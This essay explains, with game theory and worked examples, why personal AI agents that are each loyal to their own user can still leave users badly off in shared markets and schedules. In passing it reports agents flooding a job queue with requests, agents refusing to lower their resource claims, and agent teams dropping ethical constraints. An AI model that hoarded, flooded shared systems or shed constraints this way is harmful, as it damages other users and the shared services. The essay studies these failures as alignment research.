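# Honouring users' preferences when their personal AI agents interact

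## What does it mean for personal agents to honour every user's preferences?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, using that person's information and authority. People use personal agents to book travel, compare prices, arrange meetings and haggle. As more people do so, their agents increasingly use the same markets and calendars, and when one agent books a room or an appointment for its user, the other agents can no longer book it for theirs. The question is whether each agent can respect what its own user wants and is owed while every other agent does the same for someone else. Researchers study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and with ideas from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

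A small example shows most of the difficulty. Ana and Ben share a pool of ten computing hours, and each has a personal agent that requests hours for them. Ana needs six hours to finish a job and Ben needs three, so there is enough for both. Each agent may request up to ten hours. If the two requests fit within the pool, the scheduling software grants both in full; otherwise it divides the pool in proportion to the requests. But if each agent tries to get as many hours as it can, both request ten, and Ana gets five, which is too few to finish her job.

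### Who the agents act for, and what those people want

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines AI agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment, such as pressing the "book" button on a hotel's website. It defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so an agent that passes a task to a second agent is itself a user. With personal agents, the user who matters is the person at the start of the chain. If Ana's agent passes a flight search to another agent, the money and time at stake are still Ana's.

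In a shared deployment, agents of different users act on the same market, calendar or pool of resources, so each agent's actions affect the other agents' users. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user cares about the beach and must have a fitness centre, while the other wants good public transport. One agent may yield in exchange for virtual currency, then spend it later on something its user cares about more. The paper argues that aligning one agent in isolation stops being realistic once it has to deal with agents that act for other people.

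The fitness centre in that story is a requirement, which is a stated preference that the agent must meet and may not trade off. A price cap is another. The beach is an ordinary preference, which the agent can give up if the user gets enough in return.

Users leave many of their preferences unstated. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which leaves the agent to infer the size, budget and date. Users cannot solve this just by giving more instructions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the difficulty to writing a complete contract, because there are too many possible choices for anyone to rank in advance. Somebody therefore has to decide when an agent should infer a preference and when it should ask the user.

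*Project Swap* (Anthropic, 2026) measured how well agents infer preferences their users haven't stated. Employees each had a five-minute chat with Anthropic's model Claude about what they like to read, and also ranked ten books themselves. The agent's ranking matched its user's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and it may be, but random guessing would get 50%. An agent that acted faithfully on its picture of the user would still have picked the wrong book in about two pairs out of five. Stated preferences, especially requirements, are therefore a firmer test of whether an agent has honoured its user's preferences.

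An entitlement is something a user may claim regardless of what other users want, such as a guaranteed share, a veto or control of private information. When a colleague's agent looks for a meeting time, Ana may have to disclose that she is busy on Thursday at three, but she is entitled to keep the reason private, no matter how much knowing it would help the others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest another entitlement, an equal starting sum of virtual currency for every user, so that no agent enters the market with more to spend than another.

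### The pool as a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Here the players are the two agents, and a strategy is a request for between zero and ten hours. Suppose Ana and Ben value every hour they can get, even beyond what they need. Each agent's payoff is then the number of hours its user receives. Four combinations are enough to show what happens.

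| Ana's agent requests | Ben's agent requests | Ana receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7.69 | 2.31 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Ana's agent requests *a* and Ben's agent requests *b*. If *a* + *b* is at most ten, Ana receives *a*. Otherwise, she receives 10*a*/(*a* + *b*). Both expressions grow as *a* grows, so asking for more brings Ana more whatever Ben's agent does, and her agent's best response is always ten. The same reasoning applies to Ben's agent.

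An agent's best strategy depends on what the other agents do. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) applies this test to a small trading game with two people and an AI seller. In one equilibrium, the two people buy only from each other, although the AI offers a better immediate reward. The AI spends everything it earns on itself, so wealth paid to it never comes back to them.

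In the pool, requests of six and three fail this test. Ana's agent can raise its request to ten, which increases her share from 6 to 7.69 hours and pushes Ben below the three he requires. Ben's agent can do the same to Ana, and would leave her even further short of the six she requires. Only requests of ten and ten pass, and they give each user five hours. Neither agent has made a mistake or disobeyed anyone. The rules also implicitly guarantee at least five hours to a user whose agent requests ten, whatever the other agent does, but this is an hour less than Ana needs.

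If she used a more modest agent that asked only for what she needs, she would get 3.75 hours against a request of ten. Hadfield and Koh describe a game before the bargaining, in which people choose what their agents will pursue, and warn that it could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys value. In the pool, however, inflated requests don't waste any hours.

The results can be worse in real systems. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they quickly flooded it with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. Anthropic blames conformity, since similar models make similar choices and so all make the same bad one. That may well be right for the queue, but in the pool, two agents with nothing in common would still both ask for ten, because the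 incentive alone is enough.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If only the number of hours matters, five and five allows no Pareto improvement, because the whole pool is in use and any hour Ana gains is an hour Ben loses.

Suppose instead that each user cares only about whether their requirement is met. Moving from five hours each to six for Ana and four for Ben is then a Pareto improvement, because Ana's job finishes and Ben still has more than he requires. The modest requests of six and three also become an equilibrium, since neither agent can do better once its user's requirement is met. But requests of ten and ten remain an equilibrium too, so the agents can get stuck there even though both users would be content with the modest outcome. While Ben's agent requests ten, Ana's agent gets at most five hours whatever it requests, so it gains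 nothing by changing its request alone.

### Three aims that come apart

People who say that agents should respect users' preferences may want each agent to obey its own user, every user's requirements to be met, or users as a group to get the greatest total benefit. These aims hardly differ when there is only one user, but with two users they can lead to three different ways of dividing the same pool of resources.

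Suppose an hour is worth £1 to Ana and £3 to Ben, and each has told their agent to get as many hours as possible. Agents that obey split the ten hours equally, which is worth £20 in total but doesn't meet Ana's requirement. To meet both requirements, Ana must get at least six hours, and the most valuable division that allows this gives her six and Ben four, worth £18 in total. Giving Ben all ten hours produces the highest total, £30, but leaves Ana with none.

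Tomašev and colleagues call this gap the "price of fairness", meaning the difference between the largest total benefit available and the total that a fair distribution achieves. If fairness here means meeting both requirements, its price is £12. That figure depends on measuring Ana's and Ben's benefits on a common scale. Money is only a crude scale, because how many pounds an hour is worth to someone depends partly on how many pounds they have. Checking whether a requirement is met doesn't take a common scale, since one can tell whether Ana got her six hours without knowing how much she cares compared with Ben.

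The aims also diverge in practice, though less dramatically. In *Project Swap*, agents traded real books for 201 employees. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French report on the experiment, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone went home with a book. The considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Their users lost little on average, 0.02 points on a score that Anthropic computed from Claude's ranking of the books. Still, those agents gave up some of their users' benefit to help strangers, and a user might not approve of that even if the group was better off.

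*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) divides alignment differently, into three kinds. Objective alignment means that agents complete their tasks, which in a group requires their objectives to be compatible. Human value alignment means that agents keep to fundamental human values. Preferential alignment means that each agent follows its own user's understanding of those values, and the intentions and preferences that come from it.

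Carichon and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which agents for a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a commercial logistics firm have to deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. The agents all aim to deliver the aid effectively, but their users' preferences differ. The humanitarian organisation wants aid to go by need, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the firm wants low costs and fulfilled contracts. Human values also require protecting life, respecting international law and distributing aid without bias. Carichon and colleagues argue that agents which attend only to the joint task, or only to reconciling their users' preferences, will end up in conflict with those values. For instance, the two governments' agents could strike a bargain that satisfies both governments but neglects injured people who are citizens of neither.

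Carichon and colleagues propose "holistic alignment" as the standard. An agent meets it if its objectives fit with those of other agents well enough to get the task done, without compromising the balance and plurality of users' preferences and values, and while ensuring humanity's well-being. This is a reasonable description of what one would like, but it is less useful when users' wishes conflict. They accept that an optimal solution may not exist and fall back on Pareto-optimal ones, in which no user can be made better off without making another worse off, with well-defined metrics for choosing among them. But in the pool, if both users value every hour, every division that uses all ten hours is Pareto-optimal, including the one that gives Ben everything, so the choice would depend almost entirely on the metric.

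Their classification of settings is more directly useful. In a collaborative setting, all agents share one goal. In a mixed-motive setting, they work together but have their own goals, which may conflict. In a competitive setting, one agent can succeed only if another fails. Judged by their requirements, Ana and Ben are in a mixed-motive setting, because six and three add up to less than ten. If Ben required five instead, the setting would become competitive, even with the same agents and rules.

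### Many agents or one assistant

Ana and Ben could also share a single assistant, which would have both users' requirements and could assign six hours and four without a second agent outbidding it. The users might still exaggerate their needs, and the assistant would still need a rule for conflicting wishes, but one system would choose the division. If each user has a personal agent, the division results from two separate decisions, and neither agent has the authority to accept less on behalf of the other's user.

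### Why the question is practical now

Some agents already deal with other agents on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents haggled over second-hand goods for the company's staff. *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a pilot in which agents of two American companies, the distributor Gordon Food Service and its supplier Tyson Foods, exchanged information to find products and track sales. Each company kept its internal data and tools separate. In October 2026 Meta previewed a Personal Agent Protocol, a proposed standard for contact between people's agents and businesses, including the businesses' own agents.

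Direct contact between two people's assistants is further off. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended its personal assistants, which it calls dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Exame quotes Samir Ahmed, who leads technical work on dots, as saying that OpenAI wants them to communicate with one another but is not actively working on it. However, dots can share a deployment without communicating. One everyday use in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is watching several websites for apartments that fit the user's budget and preferences. If two users in the same city have similar budgets, their dots will watch the same apartments, and only one of the users can lease each apartment.

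## If every agent is loyal to its user, does every user do well?

No, loyal agents can leave all their users worse off than they need to be, even when there is enough for everyone. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a model that separates these losses from those caused by disloyal or incompetent agents.

A delegation game consists of two games with the same strategies but different payoffs. The agents choose the strategies. One game's payoffs describe what the agents pursue, and the other's describe what each outcome is worth to their users. A perfectly loyal agent has the same preferences as its user over all outcomes and all gambles between them.

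### Two cars and two routes

Two self-driving cars each carry one passenger and can take the Autobahn (A) or the beachfront road (B). A car's payoff depends on speed and comfort. It gets 6 on the Autobahn and 2 on the beachfront, but loses 3 or 2 of that, respectively, if the other car takes the same road. The passengers have different tastes from the cars, and Sourbut and colleagues give them these payoffs:

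| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | Car 1's payoff | Car 2's payoff | Passenger 1's payoff | Passenger 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A | B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| B | B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Car 1 does better on the Autobahn whatever car 2 does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if car 2 is there too, and 6 instead of 0 if car 2 is on the beachfront. The same is true of car 2, so the only equilibrium is (A, A), and the passengers get 2 and 3.

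Now suppose each car pursued its own passenger's payoffs. Passenger 1 prefers the beachfront if car 2 takes the Autobahn, and passenger 2 prefers the Autobahn if car 1 takes the beachfront. Otherwise, neither minds which road their own car takes. Loyal cars would therefore settle on (B, A), which gives the passengers 4 and 6. (A, B) is also an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because either car could switch roads without changing its passenger's payoff.

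Better cooperation between the original cars would not reliably solve the problem. Their highest possible average payoff is 4, which they get at both (A, B) and (B, A). The two outcomes are equally good by that measure, but (A, B) gives the passengers only 3 each.

In this example, loyalty is almost all the passengers need, because (B, A) happens to be the best outcome for both of them and they have nothing to compete over.

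### A bad result from loyal agents

Suppose Ana and Ben each want an appointment at a clinic, and each has an agent that can either check the clinic's website once a minute or flood it with requests. An agent that floods the site gets ahead of one that checks once a minute, but if both agents flood it, the site barely works.

| Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Ana's chance of an appointment | Ben's chance of an appointment |
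|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | 90% | 90% |
| floods | checks | 100% | 0% |
| checks | floods | 0% | 100% |
| floods | floods | 10% | 10% |

Each user wants only an appointment, and each agent pursues only that. Flooding raises Ana's chance from 90% to 100% if Ben's agent checks patiently, and from 0% to 10% if Ben's agent floods too. Ben's agent faces the same choice, so both flood. Although both agents are loyal and competent, each user ends up with a 10% chance instead of the 90% they would have had if both agents had checked patiently.

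This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a move that is better for it whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both make that move than if neither does. Sourbut and colleagues use one to prove that loyalty and competence guarantee almost nothing by themselves. In their version, each user gets 1 − *x*/2 if both agents show restraint and *x*/2 if neither does. An agent that exploits the other's restraint gets 1 for its user and leaves the other user with 0. Loyal, competent agents therefore both abandon restraint, and their users lose an average of 1 − *x* compared with mutual restraint. In the clinic example, *x* is 0.2 and the loss is 0.8. The loss approaches 1 as *x* approaches 0.

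Economists and computer scientists measure such losses with the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. For the clinic it is 9. If an hour in the computing pool is worth £1 to Ana and £3 to Ben, the equilibrium split is worth £20 and the best split £30, so the price of anarchy is only 1.5.

In some kinds of game, the price of anarchy has an upper limit. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes one minute and a narrow one that takes *x*/1,000 minutes when *x* drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone uses it and the drivers spend 1,000 minutes in total. Sending half of them down each road would cut the total to 750. The price of anarchy is therefore 1,000/750, or 4/3, and with many drivers this is the maximum for any road network where delays grow linearly with traffic. How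 much users can lose when every agent is loyal thus depends a great deal on the rules of the shared deployment.

Users can lose heavily even where their interests don't clash, as Sourbut and colleagues show with a version of the Traveller's Dilemma. Suppose an airline loses identical suitcases belonging to Ana and Ben and asks each user's agent to claim between £1 and £100, in whole pounds. If the claims match, the airline pays each user that amount. If they differ, it pays each user the lower amount, but adds £2 for the user whose agent claimed less and deducts £1 from the other's payment.

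If both agents claim £100, each user gets £100. But if Ben's agent claims £100, Ana's agent can get her £101 by claiming £99. Ben's agent then does best by claiming £98, and the undercutting continues until both claim £1. At that point neither agent can claim less, and one that claimed more would leave its user with nothing. The two users' payments never differ by more than £3, so their interests are almost the same, but each ends up with £99 less than if both agents had claimed £100. With a larger range of claims, their interests would be even more closely aligned, but they would lose a larger share of what they could have had.

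### The four measures

Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment and capability, both for each agent and for the group, to determine how much of a bad result comes from the agents' disloyalty and how much from their interaction.

The method first has to standardise the payoffs, because multiplying all of Ana's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, would not change her preferences. It subtracts a central value from each player's payoffs and divides the results by a measure of their size. In the car example, the central value is the midpoint between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, and the size is the largest distance between any of the player's payoffs and that midpoint. In the order of the table, passenger 1's payoffs of 2, 3, 4 and 3 become −1, 0, 1 and 0, and car 1's payoffs of 3, 6, 2 and 0 become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1.

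**Individual alignment** measures loyalty:

*IA* = 1 − ½ × (distance between the agent's and the user's standardised payoffs)

It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. In the car example the distance is the largest gap on any outcome. For car 1 that gap is 4/3, at (B, A), so its individual alignment is 1/3. Car 2 scores 5/6. (The largest gap makes the arithmetic easy, but it can also give a score of 0 to preferences that aren't quite opposite, so the general definition uses a different kind of distance.)

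**Individual capability** measures how well an agent pursues its own payoffs, given what the others do:

*IC* = (payoff it gets − worst it could get) / (best it could get − worst it could get)

At (A, A) car 1 scores a perfect 1, although its passenger gets the lowest of their four payoffs.

A perfect score isn't always good for users. If both suitcase agents claimed £100, each would get its user £100. The best response would have brought £101 and the worst £3, so each agent would score about 0.99, yet each user would be £99 better off than with perfectly competent agents. Agents that meet this standard won't necessarily do so well, though, because two agents that both claim £1 also meet it.

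**Collective alignment** measures how similar the agents' preferences are to one another:

*CA* = 1 − Σ (*mᵢ* / Σ*m*) × (distance between *g* and *aᵢ*)

*aᵢ* is agent *i*'s standardised payoffs, and *mᵢ* is their size before standardising. *g* is the average of all the agents' standardised payoffs, weighted by those sizes, so an agent with stronger preferences counts for more. The two cars score 1/3, and the suitcase agents score about 0.97.

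**Collective capability** measures how far the agents overcome their selfish incentives. Let *B* be the best average payoff the agents could reach and *N* their average in the worst Nash equilibrium. Let *E* be the lowest average they could settle on if each made mistakes as large as its individual capability allows. Collective capability is then the number *CC*, between 0 and 1, for which

agents' average payoff ≥ *E* + *CC* × (*B* − *N*)

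The clinic agents score 0 if they both flood the site and 1 if they both check patiently. The score measures how much the agents gain by cooperating, but not how they manage to cooperate. They might communicate, follow a norm or make binding commitments. Someone who wants to raise the score still has to find a method that works.

High collective capability doesn't help users much if the agents pursue the wrong things. In one case Sourbut and colleagues work out, the two cars choose their roads at random and average 3.5, halfway between their equilibrium and their best result. The cars do equally well whichever one usually gives way, but the passengers average between 3.75 and 4.56 if car 1 usually gives way and takes the beachfront, and only 2.75 to 2.83 if car 2 usually gives way.

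### How much can users lose?

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the users' loss, meaning the difference between the best average payoff users could have had and the one they get:

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *Mᵢ*(1 − *IAᵢ*) + *r* × [(*N* − *E*) + (1 − *CC*)(*B* − *N*)] + *R*

The first term is the loss from disloyalty. Here *n* is the number of users, *Mᵢ* is the size of user *i*'s payoffs, and *K* is a constant that depends on the distance measure. Each agent's disloyalty adds to this term in proportion to how much its user has at stake, and the term is zero when every agent is perfectly loyal.

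The part in square brackets is the agents' own shortfall. The term *N* − *E* is the harm that individual mistakes could do, which can be large even if the mistakes are small. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games the only equilibrium gives everyone their best possible result, but agents can end up close to the worst result even if each could barely improve its payoff given what the other is doing. The term (1 − *CC*)(*B* − *N*) is the harm from failing to cooperate. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the users' scale.

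*R* is the remainder that a single conversion factor, *r*, does not account for. Each agent has its own ratio *rᵢ*, the size of its user's payoffs divided by the size of its own payoffs. If these ratios differ, the agents give some users more weight than others, and a gain for the agents as a group may be a loss for the users. If all the ratios are equal, or if the agents have identical preferences, a suitable choice of *r* makes *R* zero.

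In the clinic, the agents are loyal, make no mistakes, and have the same payoffs as their users, so only the cooperation term is left. It equals 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is the users' entire loss.

The limit is much less informative for the two cars. Disloyalty contributes 2.33 and the other terms add 1.33, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 3.67. The passengers lose 2.5, and the most they could lose in any outcome is 3.5. The theorem is probably more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting how large the loss will be.

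Collective alignment affects this limit only through *R*, but Sourbut and colleagues also use it to set a limit on the gap between the best average a group can reach and the ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once. The two cars' ideal average would be 6, with each alone on the Autobahn, and the best they can reach is 4. The formula gives exactly this gap of 2, which even perfect cooperation can't close because the two cars can't both be alone on the same road.

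### Perfect scores can still favour one user

Sourbut and colleagues prove that if every agent is perfectly loyal and competent, and the agents cooperate perfectly, the result is Pareto-optimal for the users. However, it does not always give users the highest average welfare.

Individual alignment doesn't reflect how strong preferences are, because standardising removes the difference between an agent that values an hour at £1 and one that values it at £5. But when the agents cooperate, they maximise the average of their own payoffs, which depends on that difference.

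In the computing pool example, each hour is worth £1 to Ana and £3 to Ben. If the agents' payoffs match these values, perfect cooperation gives Ben all ten hours, worth £30. If Ana's agent multiplies her payoffs by five, it treats each hour as worth £5 to her. The agents then maximise their average payoff by giving Ana all ten hours, which are worth only £10 to her. Her agent still scores 1 for individual alignment, and the result is still Pareto-optimal, because any Pareto improvement would also raise the agents' average payoff, which is already at its maximum.

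If every agent exaggerated its user's payoffs by the same factor, the distortion would cancel out and the users would get their highest average payoff. But it is hard to check whether the factors match. When Ana's agent acts for her alone, multiplying her payoffs by five doesn't change its choices. A developer who tests agents with one user at a time could therefore find them perfectly loyal and miss that some will take too much from other users. Even a developer who suspected this would need a common scale for how much different users care in order to confirm it.

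### Tests on random games

Sourbut and colleagues also used simulations to test how the measures combine. At each step they generated 25 random delegation games with about ten outcomes each, varied one measure and set the others to 0.9. The users' average payoff rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Low collective alignment limited what users could get even when conditions were otherwise ideal.

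The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's limit became looser as the games grew. Another 100,000 simulated games confirmed that users can lose out when agents weight them unevenly, even if the agents are perfectly loyal and achieve their own highest average.

In a real deployment, researchers would have to estimate these scores from what agents do. Sourbut and colleagues tried this on 100 random games with between ten and 10,000 outcomes each, and found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. Alignment can be estimated by comparing an agent's payoffs with its user's on whichever outcomes occur, but estimating capability requires knowing what the agent could have achieved instead, which observers can't see if it always makes the same mistake. Distinguishing individual from collective capability also requires observing the agents acting both separately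 and together. Even then, the method gives only upper limits on the capability scores, and it assumes that no payoff is negative.

The alignment estimates may be less practical than they look, because the simulated observer can see the agents' payoffs. Nobody can read a language model's payoffs directly, and the model may not have stable ones.

### Do language-model agents fail in the same way?

No AI agents took part in those simulations, but groups of language-model agents show similar problems. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents shared a resource and received a report each round on how much the system had allocated. Some agents still refused to lower their requests, leaving others to lower theirs. Changing the agents' instructions helped but didn't eliminate the problem. This looks a lot like the clinic, where telling both agents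 how badly the site is working wouldn't give either a reason to stop.

Other failures have less to do with incentives. In *Worse Together* (2026), separate agents for several users often do worse than a single coordinator. The causes include unfinished work and requests that never reach the intended agent. In terms of the four measures, these are failures of capability more than of alignment.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to teams of agents and to single agents. The teams achieved more for the business but behaved less ethically, partly because agents working on a small piece of a task dropped the ethical constraints that applied to the whole task. The agents on a team weren't serving rival users, so the mechanism differs from the one in the clinic.

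*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Shen and colleagues' study, among others, to argue that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of these studies shows the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the trouble with current agents would remain if each were perfectly loyal. The clinic example doesn't have this limitation, because it assumes perfect loyalty and still leads to a bad result.

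### What the model leaves out

The model gives each user one agent, so it doesn't cover an assistant that two users share or a user who sends out several agents. Users also take no actions in the model, whereas in practice they choose what to tell their agents. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) analyses when honesty is their best choice.

The agents also meet only once. If the clinic agents expected to compete for appointments every week, each might hold back today so that the other would hold back next time. One-shot games may therefore make loyal agents look worse than they would be if they met repeatedly. But many agents that book or buy things will never knowingly meet again.

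Perhaps the most important limit for users is that Sourbut and colleagues judge outcomes by the users' average payoff. They say that their concepts don't depend heavily on this choice, but in an average, a requirement counts like any other preference. Giving Ben the whole computing pool doesn't lower this average, even though Ana's job doesn't finish.

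## When can every user's requirements be met at once?

Because an average can hide an unmet requirement, some researchers replace payoffs with a yes-or-no test of whether each user got enough. In a satisfaction game, each agent tries to meet a requirement but not to exceed it. Engineers developed these games for wireless networks, where a call needs a certain data rate and gains little from a higher one. Every user can get enough only if some combination of actions meets all the requirements. Even when the requirements are easily compatible, the agents may fail to find such a combination or stay with it.

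### Agents that want only enough

Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues (2011), in *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks*, define a satisfaction game by its players, their possible actions and a rule *fᵢ* for each player *i*. Given what the others do, *fᵢ* lists the actions that would meet player *i*'s requirement. A satisfaction equilibrium is a combination of actions in which

*aᵢ* ∈ *fᵢ*(*a₋ᵢ*) for every player *i*

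Here *aᵢ* is player *i*'s action and *a₋ᵢ* stands for everyone else's. In other words, every player's action is on its own list.

In the computing pool, Ana needs six of the ten hours and Ben needs three. If Ben's agent requests three, any request from six to ten by Ana's agent satisfies Ana. If Ana's agent requests six, any request from three to ten by Ben's agent satisfies Ben. Requests of six and three are therefore a satisfaction equilibrium, and neither agent has a reason to change its request. If Ben needed five hours, no division would satisfy both users, because together they would need 11.

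If agents can request only whole hours, 11 of the 121 possible combinations are satisfaction equilibria. Some involve inflated requests, such as ten and five, which give Ana 6.67 hours and Ben 3.33. But if each requested hour took even a little effort, agents that aimed only to meet their users' requirements would settle on six and three, the one combination in which neither could request less and still meet its user's requirement.

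If each agent gets a payoff of 1 when its user has enough and 0 otherwise, every satisfaction equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can get more than 1. But not every Nash equilibrium is a satisfaction equilibrium. Requests of ten and ten, for example, are a Nash equilibrium but leave Ana without enough. *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (White, Rynkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "generalized satisfaction equilibrium" for any outcome in which each agent is either satisfied or unable to become so by acting alone.

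An agent that maximises can destroy an outcome that agents seeking only enough would keep, and whether the damage can be repaired depends on whose agent it is. Suppose the agents start from six and three. If Ben's agent raises its request to ten to get him more hours, no request by Ana's agent can bring her back to six hours. If Ana's agent is the one that maximises, Ben's agent can respond by requesting five, and both users then have enough.

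In the starker case of the lost suitcases, agents that tried to maximise their users' payouts undercut each other from £100 down to £1. If each user had required only £100, neither agent would have had a reason to undercut the other.

### Do the requirements fit together?

For the pool, the test is a sum: the requirements fit if they come to ten hours or less. It gets harder when meeting one user's requirement interferes with meeting another's. Fasoulakis, Tsiropoulou and Papavassiliou (2018), in *A New Theoretical Evaluation Framework for Satisfaction Equilibria in Wireless Networks*, work out the test for two transmitters on the same radio frequency. Each can reach its required data rate by raising its power, but this adds interference for the other. Both can reach their required rates, Γ₁ and Γ₂, only if

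*a*₁₂ × *a*₂₁ < 1 / ((4^Γ₁ − 1)(4^Γ₂ − 1))

where *a*₁₂ is how strongly the first transmitter's signal reaches the second one's receiver, relative to the second's own signal, and *a*₂₁ is the reverse. Suppose the two transmitters are in identical positions. If both require a rate of 1, the interference must be weaker than a third of the wanted signal. If both require 1.5, it must be weaker than a seventh. Asking for half as much again more than halves the interference they can tolerate.

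This test leaves out the limit on each transmitter's power. With a required rate of 1, each transmitter needs power 7.5 times the noise level when the interference is a fifth of the wanted signal, and 30 times when it is three tenths. The power needed grows without limit as the interference approaches a third, so real transmitters would be unable to meet the required rate before the interference reached that level.

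With more transmitters, each requirement is still a linear inequality in the powers, and a computer can quickly check whether even a long list of those can all be met. Other kinds of requirement are much harder to check. Suppose 30 users share three appointment slots, and each must avoid the slots that certain others have. Deciding whether such a timetable exists is the same problem as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ, and nobody knows a method for this that is fast in every case. White and colleagues note that finding satisfaction equilibria is generally hard in this sense.

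Some conditions guarantee that an equilibrium exists, so there is no need to search for one. Perlaza and colleagues use one such condition for radio power. It requires that each agent's actions can be ordered from low to high, that an agent needs a higher action when others choose higher ones, and that every agent has some action high enough to satisfy it whatever the others choose. If all agents start at their lowest action, each unsatisfied agent can move up to the lowest action that satisfies it. This may leave another agent unsatisfied, which then moves up in turn. No agent ever needs to move back down, and each has a highest action, so the moves eventually stop with every agent satisfied.

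The pool doesn't meet the last condition, because when Ben's agent asks for seven hours, no request Ana's agent can make is high enough. The pool still has satisfaction equilibria, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Perlaza and colleagues suggest that an agent with no satisfying action could have the option of doing nothing, as a radio goes into standby. Adding that option would meet the condition, but Ana's job would still be unfinished.

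Randomising doesn't help much either, because if no combination of requests meets every requirement, no random mixture of combinations can meet them all with certainty. Perlaza and colleagues prove that agents can still give every user some chance of having their requirement met, as long as each requirement is met in at least one combination. But that chance can be as low as 1 in 121 if two agents with 11 possible requests each choose evenly among all of them. The agents can guarantee each user at least a 1 in 4 chance if each instead tosses a coin between two requests, one from a combination that satisfies the first user and one from a combination that satisfies the second.

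### Learning from a single bit

Even when the requirements fit, the agents may not know one another's requirements. Perlaza and colleagues describe a learning rule that needs almost no information:

1. Each agent chooses its first action at random.
2. Each agent receives one bit, which tells it whether its user has enough.
3. A satisfied agent repeats its action. An unsatisfied agent chooses again at random, with some chance of picking any of its actions.
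4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until all of them are satisfied.

An agent that follows this rule doesn't need to know what the others did, or even how much its own user received.

The rule never satisfies every user if one agent takes a "clipping action" that meets its own user's requirement whatever the other agents do, and that action makes another user's requirement impossible to meet. In the pool, any request for seven or more hours guarantees Ben his three hours and keeps Ana below the six she needs. Once Ben's agent makes such a request, it never changes the request, and Ana's agent keeps trying new ones forever. If both agents choose among whole hours from zero to ten with equal probability, this happens in 56% of runs, although the pool could meet both requirements with an hour to spare.

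Perlaza and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulation of two transmitters with 32 power levels each. The rule failed in about 30% of runs because one transmitter settled on a power level that drowned out the other. Of the successful runs, 80% took fewer than 20 rounds.

They state that the rule reaches a satisfaction equilibrium in finite time under three conditions: there are finitely many agents and actions, at least one such equilibrium exists, and each agent can always satisfy its user, whatever the others do. White and colleagues found the claims of convergence unclear and saw the rule settle on outcomes that weren't equilibria. A game with three actions for each agent confirms that the conditions aren't enough. Each cell shows who is satisfied.

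| | Ben's agent plays A | Ben's agent plays B | Ben's agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent plays A** | Ana | Ben | Ana |
| **Ana's agent plays B** | Ben | Ana | Ana |
| **Ana's agent plays C** | Ben | Ben | both |

All three conditions hold. But when only Ana's agent plays C, Ben is satisfied, so his agent doesn't change its action. The same is true of Ana and her agent when only Ben's agent plays C. Neither agent ever joins the other in playing C, so they reach the outcome that satisfies both users only if they start there.

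*Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that keep their current action when it is a best response and may otherwise switch to any action. They are certain to reach a Nash equilibrium without randomised strategies if and only if, from every starting point, some sequence of changes by unsatisfied agents alone leads to one. In a two-player game, it is enough that one equilibrium is strict, meaning that each agent would do worse by changing alone. The outcome in which both play C is not strict, because either agent could switch to A or B and still be satisfied.

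An agent that will try any change, even one for the worse, can escape cycles that can trap agents that accept only improvements. Yongacoglu and colleagues give a game in which two agents can each get 9, but agents that make only improving changes can cycle forever among outcomes worth 1 and 2.

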